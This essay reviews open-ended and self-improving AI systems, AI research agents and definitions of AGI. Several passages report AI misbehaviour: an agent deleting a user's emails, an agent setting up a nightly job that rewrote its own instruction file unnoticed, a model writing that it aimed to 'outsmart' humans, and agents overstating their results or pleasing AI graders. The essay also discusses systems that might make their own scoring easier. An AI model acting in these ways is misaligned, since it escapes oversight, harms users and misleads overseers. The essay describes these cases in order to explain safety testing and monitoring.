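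Regret, the gap between the best possible score and the learner's score, is hard to measure because the best possible score is usually unknown. Michael Dennis and colleagues, who introduced *unsupervised environment design* in 2020, estimated it by training a second agent and comparing the two agents' scores. This method can miss a useful task if both agents fail it. Regret can also remain high when there is nothing to learn. If a maze's exit is behind one of two identical doors, the best route goes straight to the correct door, but a learner can only guess which one that is.

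DeepMind trained its agent AdA with a method from the same family, using software that favoured tasks with high learning potential in a simulated world, XLand2. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA gradually learned to handle more held-out environments, some without practice and others after a few attempts. They describe its adaptation to new tasks as human-level. This is much better evidence of generalisation than POET's specialists provide, because one agent handled many tasks it had not trained on.

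AdA's new abilities eventually level off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to limits in the task space and the size of the network. They think AdA would almost certainly no longer be open-ended if given ten times as much computation. Choosing tasks well made better use of XLand2, but it could not add anything the designers had left out.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Learning progress and regret don't measure whether a task is useful. OMNI (2023) uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, since a model trained on human writing should have learned much about what people care about. For a robot that can already stack red cups, the model might predict that stacking blue ones would add little, but that learning to pour would make many new tasks possible. A later version, OMNI-EPIC, also uses the model to write new environments as code.

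Voyager, also from 2023, uses a language model to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The model suggests a task that suits the agent's current situation, such as mining stone once it has a wooden pickaxe. It then writes a program to do the task, runs it, and corrects it based on the results. Once the program works, Voyager stores it in a library so that later programs can reuse it. The model's parameters never change, so everything Voyager learns is in the library and its other records.

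Hughes and colleagues credit Voyager with working its way through Minecraft's technology tree, in which each tool makes better ones possible. It is unclear how much its choice of tasks contributed. Players have written a great deal about Minecraft online, so the model may have been reproducing the usual order of play from its training data. A game with unfamiliar rules would better test whether it can pick out tasks worth learning.

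A language model's judgment of what is interesting can also be wrong. Sheth and colleagues warn that the model may not reflect human values, and that a system guided by it could produce work that is new but uninformative, misleading or repetitive. The model may also undervalue tasks that few people have written about, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to discover something new.

### One model that sets problems and solves them

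In the early 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explored a setup in which one agent invents questions for another to answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave both roles to one language model. It sets itself three kinds of problem about short programs in the language Python:

- work out what a program returns for a given input;
- find an input that produces a given output;
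- write a program that fits a set of example inputs and outputs.

Python runs the programs and checks the answers, so nobody has to write an answer key. The model starts from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For most new problems, its prompt includes six of its earlier ones and an instruction to produce something different. The software rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different results when run twice.

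The model then tries to solve each problem, and the reward for having set it depends on the success rate $s$:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem scores 0 if the model always or never solves it, 0.75 if the model solves it in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.125 if the model solves it in 7 of 8.

Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most, but the highest reward in the formula goes to the hardest problems that the model ever solves. With eight attempts, a single success earns 0.875. The small number of attempts nevertheless pushes the model towards easier problems, because it will often fail a very hard one every time and earn nothing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is

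$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

where the second term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail. The expected reward is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, so it pays to set problems that the model solves about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts per problem, the best success rate would be only about 6%.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model that specialises in programming. Its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on problems about programs. Models trained on coding problems selected by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. The larger gain suggests that practice on self-set problems can improve performance on other kinds of task. However, the model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human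 text and code.

A further experiment tested whether the model benefited from learning which problems to set. With the full method, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.8. Training it only to solve problems, not to set them, lowered the average by 1.4 points to 45.4. The average was lower still, at 43.8, when the model didn't see its earlier problems while writing new ones. Variety may therefore have mattered more than the reward for difficulty. The experiment doesn't fully test self-chosen practice, because even the model that wasn't trained to set problems chose its own.

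### Systems that rewrite their own code

A system can also work on improving itself. Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design, changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system is a programming agent that rewrites its own harness but not the language model inside it.

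The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of its versions. In each round it picks one, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. The chosen version reads the records of its past attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version takes a programming benchmark, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker versions is useful because they sometimes lead to better ones. Two of the best version's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

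After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. It had learned, among other things, to edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and pick the best. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks used during development, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A gap like this is likely whenever people choose the best of many versions by its score on a small set of tasks.

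The improvements also carried over to a different language model and a different benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%. The harness developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original harness's score. But the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses only how to change itself, and its tasks still come from the benchmark. Its designers suggest that a future version could also develop its own tasks.

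Several successors try to improve the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses whole family lines of agents to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve, and the system can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, called a *hyperagent*, that can rewrite this procedure along with the rest of its code. The paper tests the idea on several kinds of work, including designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. During development, the task was to make the robot walk forward. The final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible, which the robot does best by jumping. The hyperagent's score on this new task rose from 0.060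 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 for a standard reward that directly measures height.

Hyperagents also learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, and their score rose from 0 to 0.710. Part of this gain was trivial, because the first version scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the two fields scored 0.590 on papers and 0.348 on robots. These scores were not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents', but nobody had to adapt the hyperagents by hand. Their improvement procedures also helped in a third field, grading solutions to olympiad problems, where the original procedure had made almost no progress.

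*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems of this kind as "fully open-ended". *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement, since the tasks, the language model and the scoring all stayed fixed. This more cautious description fits the experiments better.

### What people still decide

People set important limits in all of these systems:

| System | Possible tasks | Judge of success | Where it stopped or levelled off |
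|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Courses with five adjustable features, each with a maximum | Score in a simulator | Runs of up to 25,200 rounds; obstacles can't exceed their maximum size |
| AdA | 25 billion variants in XLand2 | Rewards in the simulated games | Novelty began to level off after about a month |
| Voyager | Whatever Minecraft allows | A language model | A set number of prompts |
| Absolute Zero | Three kinds of problem about Python programs | Python | 500 training steps; the smallest model levelled off earlier |
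| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming benchmarks | The benchmarks' tests | 80 rounds; whether more would help is an open question |
| Hyperagents | Benchmarks in four fields | Fixed scoring rules | 80 or 100 rounds in the main experiments |

Absolute Zero gives the learner the most freedom of these systems, because there is no practical limit to the number of programs it can write. But it can't set itself history questions, because Python can't check the answers. A reliable automatic judge makes self-directed practice possible but limits it to subjects where such a judge exists. Voyager avoids this restriction by using a language model as its judge, at the risk of accepting work that only looks successful.

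Letting a system choose how it is scored would remove the restriction, but the system might simply make the scoring easier. The main *Hyperagents* experiments didn't let the system change its scoring, so they don't show what would happen if it could.

### Can people test such a system in advance?

Sheth and colleagues argue that one round of safety tests is not enough for an open-ended system. Testers can examine only what the system has done so far, but an open-ended system will, by definition, later do things that are harder to predict. For example, a system for scientific discovery might produce harmless results for months and then find a way to make a dangerous biological agent.

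The argument shows only that later behaviour is hard to predict. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the system can do. An unpredictable program that can only design obstacle courses is a much smaller concern than one that can order chemicals.

Sheth and colleagues support their case with reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people use for everyday computer work. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its software condensed its notes and dropped an instruction to ask first. This long-running agent had lost an instruction, not chosen a new task for itself. In a more relevant report, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the effects for two weeks. A test before the job started would have examined an agent with different instructions.

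People could respond by limiting the tasks a system may take on. Sheth and colleagues themselves suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, and limiting how much complexity or novelty each step may add. But a limited set of tasks can still be far too large to test completely. At one task per second, checking all 25 billion variants in XLand2 would take almost 800 years. Testers would have to rely on samples, which could miss rare failures.

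Limits on each step are not enough either, because small changes add up. In POET, the largest stumps on a course grow by at most 0.2 units per change, but ten such changes can raise them from their initial height to one that counts as challenging. A system would also need a limit on the total change, or new tests at regular intervals.

Limiting what a system can affect is often easier than listing what it might try. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts its access to the rest of the computer, and each run has a time limit. Its archive also records which version produced which change, so people can trace a problem back to its source. These measures don't require anyone to predict what feature the system will add to itself next, but they depend on the sandbox working and offer less protection once people use the system's code elsewhere.

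Absolute Zero shows why people should also monitor systems during training. A version based on Meta's Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart" groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. One passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but the model wrote its own practice problems during training, so nobody could have reviewed them all beforehand.

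Sheth and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving two worsens the third. The household robot faces a version of this trade-off. If its owner let it practise only with plastic cups and only while someone was watching, it would be safe, but it would learn slowly and would never learn to use the stove.

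## Do today's models find good problems as well as they solve given ones?

Research is a good area for testing this, because choosing the right problem can matter more there than solving it skillfully. A scientist can spend years running careful experiments on a question that doesn't matter to anyone. Researchers choose a question, a method and the next experiment, and then decide what the result means. A model could be good at some of these choices and bad at others.

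### Famous problems that people had chosen

AI's most impressive results of 2026 were on long-standing problems. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The institute's official description had listed this as one of the results that would solve the problem. So people had chosen the question and defined what would count as an answer, and a computer checked the proof.

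OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about where the approach came from. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Terence Tao reported on his blog that, in November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen without any outside force.

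Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude that month. The result alone doesn't show whether Alpöge or Claude chose the approach.

There is less doubt about a result on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method that finds one without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in November 2026 and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra). They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

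In all these cases, experts had long agreed that the question was worth answering, and any proposed answer would be either right or wrong. Finding a long proof involves many decisions about which intermediate result to try next, so the models must be able to choose well while working toward a fixed goal. But their success is not evidence that they could have identified a question worth answering.

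### Inventing a method

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method without being told what it should look like. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the agents tried to improve a model's training as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization does. In that technique, which came from a recent paper the agents' models had never seen, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

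This is a demanding standard, because the human technique worked well enough to publish and most projects with a similar budget probably don't produce anything as good. It would be useful to know how many human researchers could match it with the same money and time. Two newer models that already knew of the technique did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so a lack of ideas can't be the only thing limiting models.

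### Taking on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two human-written papers that were not yet public. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers, having spent months on the same questions, could judge the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

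The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors said the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own first ideas, but the agents went wrong afterwards. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent tested its hypotheses in small experiments, dropped each one that failed, and then wrote a paper concluding that the approach could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

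AI reviewers also read the agents' drafts. One of these reviewers saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Each agent spent less than half of its model budget, so it could have paid for new experiments.

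Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed nearly all the same failings.

Newer models still have some of these problems. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard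 to notice when they should start again.

### Judging proposals

A researcher who can't yet invent a good project might still recognise one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them. Each model tested had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best and was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

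With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so four months of rapid progress on other benchmarks had apparently not improved results on this test.

The results were more favourable to the models when the two proposals answered different questions, which is closer to choosing a problem. Fable 5 agreed with people on 69% of these 74 pairs. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. Part of the models' weakness may therefore come from misunderstanding what the researchers valued, which better instructions might correct.

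The test also measures agreement with people, not whether the research would have succeeded. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but it also relies on human judgement, because its labels come from the scores that conference reviewers gave the finished papers. A model that correctly disagreed with the human judges would lose marks on either test.

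### Choosing experiments when there is a score

Models do much better when they can measure their progress. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide "research taste" into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and test the last two. Their eight tasks are secret, but they published an unused example. In it, the researcher must select 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages to train a small language model. The model should then predict good-quality text in all nine languages as well as possible.

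The model under test describes each experiment to a second agent instead of writing the code itself. The second agent, which is the same in every run, carries out the experiment and reports the score. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one chip or 120 hours have passed. This tests the model's choice of experiments separately from its programming skill. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard.

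If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent gain is mostly that models need less chip time to reach a good result.

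This is strong evidence that a model can decide what to do next at least as well as an expert when someone has set the goal and each experiment returns a score. To test how much depended on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also see the scores when they did the tasks, and might have lost as much efficiency without them.

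The models rarely needed to invent anything. A language model classified 540 of their chosen solutions by novelty and put none in the top category, which required a component that did not exist in the literature. It put none of the experts' solutions there either. Since 72% of the experts' solutions combined known components, the tasks seem to reward tuning and combining known methods.

The people were better at checking whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study similarly gave up promising ideas after one small test. Relying on so little evidence does less damage in TasteVal, where the next score can expose a mistake, than in an open question,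 where the agent may build the whole project on that mistake.

### Beating people's ideas

Another success comes from *alignment* research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small language models. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a true answer to agree with the user. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. Public benchmarks measured the improvement, and another benchmark that the agents never saw tested whether it carried over.

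The best method reduced the fault on the unseen benchmark in all ten cases. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had also collected ideas from 28 researchers with experience of the subject. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because their result is the highest of about 150 attempts. The people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

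A second comparison tested choice more directly. The agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own starting point in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so the human ideas gave no measurable advantage. However, the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and they read the same survey of the literature in every run, so the two groups may have ended up pursuing similar ideas. A poor starting point also probably does little harm when the agents get a score after every attempt, because they can soon abandon it.

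People had chosen the ten faults and the benchmarks, and a good score on a benchmark doesn't always lead to a better product. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude tried to get the most out of a strong model by using a weaker one to train it. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers had recovered 23%. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method made no significant difference to a model that Anthropic sells. Chen and colleagues came closer to success on a commercial model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% in an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version.

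### When agents set their own questions

In some experiments, agents also choose the research question. In one, 936 agents worked for 12 weeks within broad themes people had selected. Each agent chose a hypothesis and produced a study, and the agents criticised one another's work in chat rooms they had set up. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, the organisers compared the studies with recent human papers without knowing which were which. The agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents kept to small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

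The 69-point gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability. People often drop a dull project before writing it up, whereas each of the 936 agents published a study. The agents may also have studied small models because those were cheap to run. But these explanations don't seem enough to explain such a large gap, and the agents had every opportunity to be original.

In *A Society of Researchers* (2026), simulated laboratories of agents chose to study how to build a large model out of a smaller trained one. They then asked questions nobody had assigned, such as when to enlarge the model and what the result costs to run. One laboratory's paper led to another's experiment, and some laboratories reached conflicting answers, which a later round was meant to settle. This resembles the open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues describe, in which new work builds on old. However, the results cover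 only a few rounds, and no outside reviewers have judged whether the questions were good. A coordinator called the mayor also issued calls for research, which narrowed as the laboratories' work did.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, removes another source of doubt by reporting every run, not just the best. An agent looked for problems in other fields that a recent technology might solve, discarded weak candidates and asked a different model to criticise the rest. All five final runs produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers rated these at or near workshop level (workshops are smaller and less selective than main conferences). But in the 13 development runs, the subjects of the papers shifted greatly when Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that set the research area, so the person who writes those sentences may still be making much of the choice.

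### Why choosing lags behind solving

The obvious explanation is training. Reasoning models learn largely by trial and error. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works for proofs and computer code, but no program can check whether a research question was worth asking, and people may not know for years. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy found that an agent could take a training set-up he had tuned by hand for months and improve it in one night. But according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he doesn't expect such gains to carry over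 smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

Training on scores can also teach a model to produce whatever gets a high score. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the model as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly. These are one reviewer's impressions, but they fit Astra's poor results in Hong and Wang's tests.

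Factors other than checkable answers also affect how well models do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working without help completed 79% of the company's research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code with which a finished model answers users. People can test such code by running it, so something else must make these tasks difficult. Models can also improve at a skill without being rewarded for it specifically. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models may have become better at choosing experiments as a by-product of general progress.

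Taste is also hard to teach because people disagree about it. The researchers who scored the TASTE proposals agreed only 53% of the time at first, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by having them discuss their disagreements and then keeping only confident judgements with a clear difference in score. Conference reviewing has the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees judged the same papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Training a model on judgements like these would teach it a lot of noise.

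Disagreement can't explain every failure, however. Human and AI reviewers agreed that the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad, and largely agreed on why. This suggests that a model may be able to recognise a poor project before it can produce a good one, in which case developers could use its verdicts as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so AI reviewers that reject everything would have given the same result. They would also have to identify good papers before anyone could rely on them.

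Another possibility is that models can choose better than they usually do but people seldom ask them to. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly followed the literature, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. When a further experiment accepted only methods that an AI judge considered new, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. It did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in a separate behavioural audit. At a conference for research by AI agents, one of the three top papers came from an idea that ChatGPT proposed after an engineer, Silvia Terragni, described her company's problems to it. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* also quotes a participant who found the papers she saw correct but "neither interesting nor important".

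Models can choose a problem to work on when asked. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and picked a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. The idea is specific and plausible, but only sales will show whether it was a good choice.

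A proposal can also look better than it turns out to be. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which experts judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. After other experts carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the human projects. The models in that comparison are old, and the survey found no repeat with newer ones. The 936 agents mostly chose small variations even though they were free to choose. Asking for originality helps, but the evidence so far suggests that training and the difficulty of scoring taste matter more.

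ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 and intends it to measure invention. ARC Prize did not need to score taste in its earlier tests, because a designer had fixed the right answer to each puzzle and the winning condition of each game. Nobody can write down an invention in advance this way. The designers could set a measurable goal that many inventions might reach, as TasteVal does, but they would still be choosing the problem. If they let the system choose the problem, they would need judges who agree with one another more often than TASTE's researchers did at first.

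## Would a system that could do every listed task have general ability?

Nobody can list every task people will want a machine to do, which complicates the definition of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the stated goal of several leading AI companies. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Definitions of AGI differ mainly on whether it means being able to do a wide range of tasks or being able to learn them.

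### Definitions based on tasks

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Wages and prices roughly indicate which work counts. But *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that some things people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. Employment figures could also understate a system's ability, because it might be kept out of jobs it can do for legal or social reasons. AGI is still OpenAI's mission, but its chief executive's latest statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does not define the term.

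Morris and colleagues grade systems by performance and breadth. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one beats 90% of skilled adults, an "exceptional" one beats 99%, and a "superhuman" one beats everyone. A general system earns a grade only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. Suppose there are 100 such tasks, and a system beats 99% of skilled adults on 40 but only matches unskilled people on the other 60. Its general grade would still be the lowest, "emerging AGI", which Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT in September 2023.

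This scheme has only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses tests of human mental abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten areas taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis, and each area counts for 10% of the total score.

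| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The project's website gives scores only for these two models, so it does not show how close the leading models of late 2026 are. A system could score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, without being able to store any new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, but they leave out physical skills, so a system could reach 100% and still be unable to make coffee.

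*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, proposes using held-out tasks to test ten faculties separately, including learning, attention and social understanding. A system's score in each faculty would be the share of people it beats in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Separate scores would show that a system was excellent at mathematics but poor at learning, which an average would hide.

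### Definitions based on learning

ARC Prize follows Chollet's definition of intelligence in defining AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system with a very long list of skills could fail to meet this definition, and a system could meet it before it had learned much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the difference between task performance and general ability in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office, the grocery store and the hardware store, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her three routes, so a test of them would rank her first. But Beth can drive to places she has never been, and could plan a way round rush-hour traffic.

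The main argument against defining AGI by a list is that the world keeps adding tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks and adds 50 each year. One system can do all 1,000 because its makers prepared it separately for each, but it learns nothing by itself. Another can do only 700 at first but learns 100 more each year without help. A test on the first day would favour the first system. If its makers do no more work on it, the second overtakes it after three years and can do all the company's tasks after six. After ten years, the first system can do only two-thirds of them.

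Morris and colleagues accept that no one can list everything a general intelligence could do, and they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They also require a general system to be able to learn new skills, because developers can't prepare it for every use in advance. If testers invent tasks after a system is finished, its makers can't have prepared it for each one. In this form, a definition based on tasks is much closer to one based on learning than the usual contrast suggests.

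Definitions based on learning also require testers to choose tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that such definitions have a clear measure, the speed of adaptation, while definitions based on performance require an ever-growing set of benchmarks. But testers have to measure speed on particular tasks. A system that learns grid games quickly may learn bookkeeping slowly, and no one can test every skill a human can acquire. Someone who needs a tax return by tomorrow may also care more about what a system already knows than about how fast it learns.

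### When the list includes building AI systems

A list of tasks could also include learning a new job, or building an AI system that can do it. If a system could do either for any job, its makers would not need to update it whenever the world changed. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops this idea in detail.

Drexler thinks of AI as a collection of services, each of which performs some kind of task, such as translating text or designing aircraft. Developing AI is itself a set of tasks, so AI services could take those over. Suppose a government introduces a new tax form. One service could work out what the form requires and design a model to fill it in. Others could gather examples, train the model, look for faults and test it before release. The collection of services would then have gained a skill, even if the finished model never learned anything again.

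Drexler describes the general ability as "a pool of functionality" rather than a thing or an agent. In his slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote more bluntly, "Automated service development is general intelligence."

This is a good answer to the argument about new tasks, provided the services do all the development. If engineers still choose the training data and decide when the new model is good enough, part of the ability is theirs, as it was with Figure's coffee-making robot. AI can't yet do everything AI researchers do, as Epoch AI found when it asked agents to invent a training method. But adapting an existing model to a new form requires much less invention, so services might cover many ordinary jobs before they can replace researchers.

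Drexler and ARC Prize would still disagree about efficiency. If the services need a million completed forms to learn what a clerk learns from ten, but can learn any task this way, they have general intelligence by Drexler's criterion and not by ARC Prize's. This matters in practice when examples are scarce. If only ten completed forms exist and nobody can simulate more, the services can't learn the job, however much money is spent. Their inefficiency then limits which tasks they can do, as well as making tasks more expensive.

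Adding "learn a new job" to a list also makes an average score misleading. If the list has 1,000 items of equal weight, a system that fails only that one scores 99.9%, even though it would still need its makers' help with every new job. To check that item, testers would need a varied sample of jobs that are new to both the system and its makers. Watching the system learn one job isn't enough, because its makers might have chosen that job for it.

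Where the ability lies affects what people can do with it. Someone who copies the tax-form model to another computer gets a program that fills in one form, because the ability to learn other forms remains with the development services. Drexler expected different services to run on largely separate systems. Today a single language model can translate, write code and prove theorems, so ability is more concentrated than he expected. But its abilities still depend partly on the tools and memory around it.

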